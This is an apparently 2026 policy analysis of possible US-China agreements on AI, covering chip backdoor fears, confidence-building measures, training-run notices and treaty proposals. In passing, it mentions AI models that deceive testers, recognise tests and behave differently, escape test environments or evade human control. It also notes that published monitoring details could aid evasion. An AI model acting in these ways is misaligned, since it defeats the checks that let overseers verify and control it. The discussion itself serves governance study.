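Beijing also worries that Washington might be able to control American chips remotely. On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, and the CAC cited claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or remote off switch.

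The CAC published no technical evidence, and the summons also suited a government that wanted companies to buy domestic chips. But the fear has some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools. Researchers at Fudan University write that the January 2026 rule requiring H200 chips to go through the United States for testing increased Chinese concern about tampering. They also think accepting such tests would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

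This rules out some of the most convenient checks, at least at first. A chip that signs messages to prove its location, or certifies which program it ran, does much of what the CAC said it feared. Beijing is more likely to accept power meters and trusted clusters that both countries build and examine. China could also let inspectors study its own chips at Chinese sites, though this would expose Huawei's technology.

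### Sovereignty, the United Nations and the September replies

Camp and Bachman find that Chinese policy papers on AI consistently call for the United Nations to lead, for developing countries to have more say, and for international rules to respect each country's own policies. In 2023 China also supported UN discussions about creating an international institution to govern AI. These positions conflict, because an institution that inspected data centres could hardly defer to every country's own practices. China resolved the same conflict for chemical weapons by accepting rules that apply equally to all members.

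Camp and Bachman suggest that China prefers the UN partly to keep the United States from controlling safety standards. That seems likely, but China's interest in the UN is not purely tactical. It co-sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, and Washington supported a Chinese resolution a few months later. The greater difficulty is that Trump rejects global regulation of AI, which makes the UN the forum Washington is least likely to accept, even though Beijing trusts it most.

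The foreign ministry's replies in September 2026 to the calls for a slowdown contain most of these themes. On the 14th, asked about Amodei's essay, spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He sounded more open the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

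Trump's adviser David Sacks claimed that week that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, but Guo's two published answers contain no explicit refusal. Guo criticised the people calling for a slowdown and offered no pause, and he did not address disclosure or verification. Beijing accepted a bilateral dialogue and incident channel later that month, so its preference for the UN does not rule out agreements with Washington.

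### Reasons to agree

China's leaders have their own reasons to fear powerful AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to build monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects only encouraging statements. But Xi's concern also appears in technical guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released in September, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. It even recommends that developers check safety during training, although it is not legally binding, as analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

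The Chinese Communist Party values control, so it has little to gain from AI agents that nobody controls. It could also learn from American notices how far ahead the United States is in AI.

Dong makes the clearest Chinese case for verification and rejects the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating, since the Cold War rivals did not wait for trust. AI systems could keep tamper-resistant records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and outsiders could check these records without seeing the model's weights.

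Dong also sees limits to the comparison with arms control. A missile does not change its behaviour because an inspector is watching, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Developers also update models quickly, so a certificate can soon be out of date. Dong therefore wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. These proposals mainly concern what finished models can do. Dong does not ask governments to declare their training runs, though keeping records of those runs would be a natural extension of the proposals.

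The November paper by Shih and colleagues comes closer to a working programme. It proposes to replace broad goals that are too vague to verify, such as "we develop AI responsibly", with specific claims that someone can check, such as "this site did no large training run in March". It sorts the methods for checking them into oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. Its Chinese authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two scholars of international relations, and having authors from both countries partly answers the complaint that Americans write all the rules.

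### How much influence do these scholars have?

Chinese scholars seem to help shape the discussion but not decide policy. AI Safety in China cautions that the expert views it collects are not official policy, though they affect the domestic debate. Some experts are close to the government or used to serve in it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Associated Press reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

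They also have regular contact with Americans. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The talks produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which would help negotiators define an incident or a training run. But Camp and Bachman found that most such dialogues drew on people from foreign policy and the military, with too few engineers and company representatives.

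Xi's speeches and the September framework contain warnings about loss of control similar to those scholars have made, though officials may have reached this view independently. Officials have not yet taken up the case for verification to the same extent. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents. Beijing agreed to one in September, but Washington had proposed it.

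Other Chinese scholars expect little from the current diplomacy. After the Shenzhen summit, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that meetings between leaders were unlikely to change the relationship substantively and warned against "excessive illusions", according to The Straits Times. Shih and colleagues themselves write that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require work with public authorities and industry. In China, that means persuading ministries and the security services, whose officials have said almost nothing publicly about letting foreigners check a training run.

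## Which agreements have been proposed, and which could be reached?

Published proposals for a US-China agreement on AI range from an exchange of testing methods, which would reveal almost no sensitive information, to a worldwide ban on large training runs, with inspectors in data centres. Officials could start on the least demanding proposals at their next meeting, but the ban would require both governments to give up a race that each says it must win.

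### Exchanging methods without bargaining

The most modest proposal came from the Brookings Institution in July 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to explain how they test models before release and keep them under control. The meetings would cover only hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

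Under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, neither government would trade concessions. If Washington adopted a stricter test, it would do so because the test was useful, whether or not Beijing followed. They interpret the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons similarly. In their view, each side wanted human control for its own reasons, and the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. The talks they propose would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and American pressure on Chinese companies to stop releasing their model weights.

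Other analysts want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire hopes for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests red lines on matters such as AI-assisted hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks can't achieve either idea.

Under one proposal, the United States and China would disclose how they test their models but not the scores. Neither side would be making any claim about its models, so there would be nothing to verify. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends much the same, and singles out tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control.

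Scientists from the two countries already work together on AI safety without their governments. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on safety research, included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IFP notes that companies from both countries also signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Officials could add what they have learned from classified tests, but they would be reluctant to share it, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon shows which steps in building it are difficult.

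The better reply is that officials need to know each other before an emergency. Whether talks achieve this depends on who attends. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the 2024 Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials. This could easily happen again, since trade officials now lead the talks on both sides.

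The Center for American Progress would add a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling models should be public. This could benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers who used American safety research would be less likely to lose control of a model. Some details would still be worth withholding, since a full description of how a developer monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring.

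### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes misunderstandings between rivals less likely without limiting what either can build. War on the Rocks classifies the September dialogue and incident channel as such measures. Under measures of this kind, each government would disclose serious incidents, but neither could verify that the other had disclosed them all.

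In Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, researchers at IAPS argue for a "lightweight, but formalized" notification system, which they think may be easier to agree on than it looks.

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI. The phrase comes from a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. In it, CCTV asked the two sides to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition, and demanded that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies, including through outside audits.

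The Center considers the second condition mostly met because state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, since the audit requirement is a state law rather than a national one and the federal testing framework is still secret.

A good definition would have to cover cases like one from spring 2026. War on the Rocks recounts that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American military operation against Iran. A duty to report incidents might produce no warning in such a case, because no model has escaped and no computer has been attacked. It would therefore be useful to add a duty to answer urgent questions to the channel, so that an official holding a false report could quickly check it with the other side.

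Voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But it notes that a break from an established routine can serve as an early warning, and an unanswered hotline is little worse than having none.

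### A sample notice of a training run

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the United States and China give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, as Washington and Moscow have done since 1988. The two countries could give similar notice of large AI training runs, although neither government has publicly suggested doing so.

The closest published text is *Article IV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, part of MIRI's draft treaty. It requires a report to an international agency before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with an estimate of the total FLOP and all the training code. The code would reveal much of how the developer trains its models, which is far more than a notice between rivals needs. A simpler one might look like this, with invented entries:

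| Item | Entry | What the recipient could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and number | United States, notice 4 of 2027 | How many large runs the sender has declared this year |
| Start | 15 March 2027 | Roughly when to expect a new model |
| Expected total | 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning | How the run compares with the recipient's own |
| Expected end | 23 June 2027 | Together with the total, the speed of the cluster |
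| Site | Number 12 on an agreed list | Which building to watch, or to target |
| Chips | 29,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic | The sender's chip supply and how efficiently it uses the chips |
| Records | Hashes due 14 days after the end | Nothing, until both sides agree on a check |

To hide the size of the cluster, the sender would have to leave out the end date as well as the chips, because the recipient could otherwise calculate the size from the total and the two dates.

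Either government would hesitate to share a training run's end date, site and chips, so these could go into a sealed annex. The sender would keep the annex and hand over only its hash. If the two governments later agreed to check the run, the sender would open the annex and the recipient would check that it matched the hash. The sender would have to add a long random number to the annex before calculating the hash. Otherwise the recipient could try every plausible combination of site, chips and date until one matched.

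With the annex sealed, Beijing would learn how often American developers start large runs and roughly how big they are, some of which it can already estimate from company announcements and construction sites. Washington would learn the same about China. A year without any Chinese notices would be more sensitive information, because it would suggest either that export controls had kept Chinese developers below the threshold or that Beijing was hiding runs. A government with no runs to report might be tempted to announce some that never took place. The duty to deposit hashes of the records would make this riskier, because the other side could later ask to see the records.

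An honest government would still be giving information to a rival that could simply stay silent. But silence becomes harder to maintain once a company releases the model. A common rule of thumb puts the main training run at six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

- 6 x 405 billion x 15.6 trillion = about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

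This estimate matches Meta's own figure. Chinese companies release the weights of most of their models, so American analysts can count the weights, but they need to get the amount of training data from the company or other evidence. If the estimate were far above the threshold and Washington had received no notice, it could ask why. Beijing could seldom do the same with American models, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret. Neither government could check for models that a developer never released.

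Each government could also confirm every quarter that it had declared all the training runs it knew of, so that omitting one would be a clear breach. It would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report their runs. With that rule, notices could start within months, but until there were better checks, they would be reliable mainly for models that the public eventually sees.

### Checking a few narrow claims

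A more ambitious agreement would let each side verify a few specific claims about the other's data centres, along the lines Shih and colleagues describe. To check that a site hosted no large training run in a given month, an auditor could read the operator's records, inspectors could install a power meter, or trusted computers could repeat random parts of the declared work. The two governments would disclose only what is needed to verify these claims.

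An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography can answer the secrecy objection, because it can prove a result without revealing the underlying data. Someone would still have to check that the data are genuine.

IFP proposes that the two governments use their dialogue to discuss which verification methods they would accept, and whether inspectors should come from the other country or a third party. In the United States, the testing centre and industry would form a consortium to build test equipment and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. The costs look manageable for governments. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a first small data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign spies, and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one.

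IFP suggests an "if-then" rule to prepare for AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Governments would agree in advance on signs of severe danger, such as a model finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a model showed one of these signs, its developer would move chips and staff from automated research to safety work or to serving customers. IFP thinks AI could still improve faster under this rule than it does today.

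Verifying that shift would be difficult. AI research agents spend much of their time on inference, as do models that serve customers, so a meter that can tell training from inference would not show whether 50,000 chips were serving customers or running 50,000 research agents. IFP itself warns that each side could gain by claiming to manage a risk without doing so. Verification should therefore start with claims about large training runs, for which methods are more developed.

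Beijing may also distrust this proposal because the same IFP report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better American intelligence on China's computing. The report argues that the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, gives Washington time and bargaining power. It also estimates that the computation needed for a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer eight months behind would need only about a fifth of the computation the leader used to reach the same ability, so dangerous abilities would spread to China in any case. That is a good reason to cooperate, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why the United States wants to widen the gap first.

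Joint research on methods is the part most likely to survive these suspicions. It commits nobody to an inspection, and Bucknall and colleagues count it among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. Engineers will be able to verify only narrow claims at first, and clearing one building for one month may prove very little. But they can use the same meter and procedure in the next building, and inspectors would find out what goes wrong before anything important depended on these methods.

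### Banning large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is among the most restrictive proposals. It would stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using today's models.

Under the draft, new training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Article IV adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the main run, so that nobody could use reinforcement learning to make an existing model much stronger. It would be illegal to train DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again, since the institute estimates that they took about 4 x 10^24 and 5 x 10^24 FLOP respectively.

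The draft agreement would require states to disclose where their AI chips are and how they use them. Clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, could run only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. It would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient or verification harder. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

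An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could also verify the other's compliance by its own means. Against countries that refused to join, the coalition would use chip export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt dangerous projects if needed. If disruption meant sabotaging or bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, enforcing the agreement could start a war.

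Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The limits for small clusters look weaker than that. By the H100 arithmetic used earlier:

- 16 chips x 3.5 x 10^19 FLOP per day = 5.6 x 10^20 FLOP per day
- 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days
- 10^23 FLOP takes about 180 days

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore pass the first threshold in under three weeks. It could also download an existing model, reach the limit on further training in six months, and continue past it. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so this would take longer in practice, but the treaty would still depend on whistleblowers and police work to stop such training.

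The deeper dispute is about whether the danger justifies the treaty's drawbacks. The institute admits that the treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform humans at every task. Most of the researchers gave a lower figure, and a government that shares their view will find the drawbacks too great, even with better verification.

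Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and describe a staged path towards the full agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic agreement, in which developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of their models, security and management.

### What other states would add

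Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would matter most, because a register of chips has to start at the factories. Several of them, including Japan and South Korea, already work with the United States on supply chains through Pax Silica. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would be difficult to include because China claims the island as its territory and would not sign a treaty with the Taiwanese government. The IAEA's work in Taiwan is a precedent. The agency has inspected nuclear sites there for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member.

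Countries that host data centres would have to consent to inspections on their soil. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building very large sites, and IFP notes that American and Chinese developers already use a lot of computing power in third countries. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, which hosted or were due to host American missiles, agreed separately to admit Soviet inspectors.

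The European Union's notification rule could help reveal undeclared models. If a developer notified the European Commission of a large model that the developer's government had never declared, the Commission would know of the omission. It could tell others only if the law or the developer allowed it to share confidential information.

An agency like the IAEA could give smaller states a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends sharing safe uses of AI with members, as the IAEA helps its members with civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes access to advanced chips as the main incentive, but acknowledges that such institutions may take years or decades to build. Chips would be a strong incentive for Brazil or Indonesia but a weaker one for China, which is replacing American chips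 with its own and would see the offer as a way to keep it dependent.

UN bodies have expertise and legitimacy but no inspectors for AI. In its brief on verification, the UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that reports by developers do not replace outside oversight. The UN could at least collect notices from states, as it collects annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. But Trump's opposition to global rules makes a larger role unlikely for now.

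China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Iran, Vietnam and three other states signed two weeks later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch, though China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places the organisation outside the UN system.

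WAICO is unlikely to carry out inspections soon. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source software. This work could help in a small way, for instance by producing a common format for reporting computation. But the United States is very unlikely to accept inspections by an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

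### Two countries first, or many?

The number of countries an agreement needs depends on its terms. A US-China exchange of notices is still useful without France or the Emirates, because each side learns about its main rival. But a ban loses its value if other countries stay out, because they could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next country would probably need only a couple of years.

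Two governments can also settle details faster than 30, and the September agreement shows that the US and China can do so even though they disagree about who should write the rules. MacCarthy and Schonander propose letting the bilateral talks grow into a wider network of specialists, separate from WAICO and American-led coalitions. IFP wants the existing international network of AI testing institutes, which does not include China, to work with Chinese institutes on common methods.

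Other countries may refuse to join if the United States and China write the rules without them. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the other negotiators. Most states joined within a few years, but China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. A US-China agreement on notices should therefore use a format that other countries can adopt. Negotiators should also consult Taiwan's manufacturers, South Korea, the Netherlands and the main host countries before designing a chip register.

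### Which options are within reach?

The ratings below are judgments about early December 2026.

| Agreement | Technical readiness | Political acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | High: it needs meetings and the right people | High: both governments have agreed to a dialogue, and Bessent expects it to cover testing |
| Incident warnings | High for the line, medium for the warnings: companies may discover an incident late | Fairly high: agreed in September, but without a public definition or staff |
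| Notice of large training runs | High for sending notices, low for proving that none is missing | Low to medium: it restrains nobody, but neither government has proposed it and both lack the domestic rule |
| Checks of a few narrow claims | Medium: some methods work in small experiments, and none has run across a large site | Medium for joint research, low for foreign equipment in working data centres |
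| Verified ban on large runs | Low to medium: inspectors could start at known sites, but small clusters and hidden chips would escape | Very low: Trump rejects limits, and Beijing has offered no pause |

Outside experts largely agree with the assessment in the last row. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

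### What could change the ratings?

A serious accident could change the political ratings within weeks. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline in eight months, and the attack on Hugging Face probably helped produce the incident channel. But an accident can also turn the two sides against each other, especially if an American model damages something in China and Washington is slow to explain. IFP worries that a frightened public would demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. An accident also would not speed up the technology much, because engineers would still need years to test equipment for monitoring a large data centre.

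A change in America's lead in AI would affect both governments' willingness to reach an agreement. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more room to approve talks. If China caught up, Trump might lose that confidence, but American officials would have more reason to want Chinese notices, and the Chinese argument that openness hurts the weaker side would be much less persuasive. If automated research instead let American companies pull far ahead, American officials would have little to learn from China's declarations, and Chinese officials would have more to fear from making them.

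A change of government affects the easiest agreements most, because a political commitment lasts only as long as leaders want to keep it. Trump cancelled the American reporting rule on his first day back in office, and his successor could just as easily drop the incident channel or add training notices to it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but if verification takes five years of serious work, as Harack and colleagues estimate, methods begun now would not be ready before late 2031. The present governments probably won't be able to sign a well-verified limit on training, but they can decide whether anyone builds the tools to verify one.
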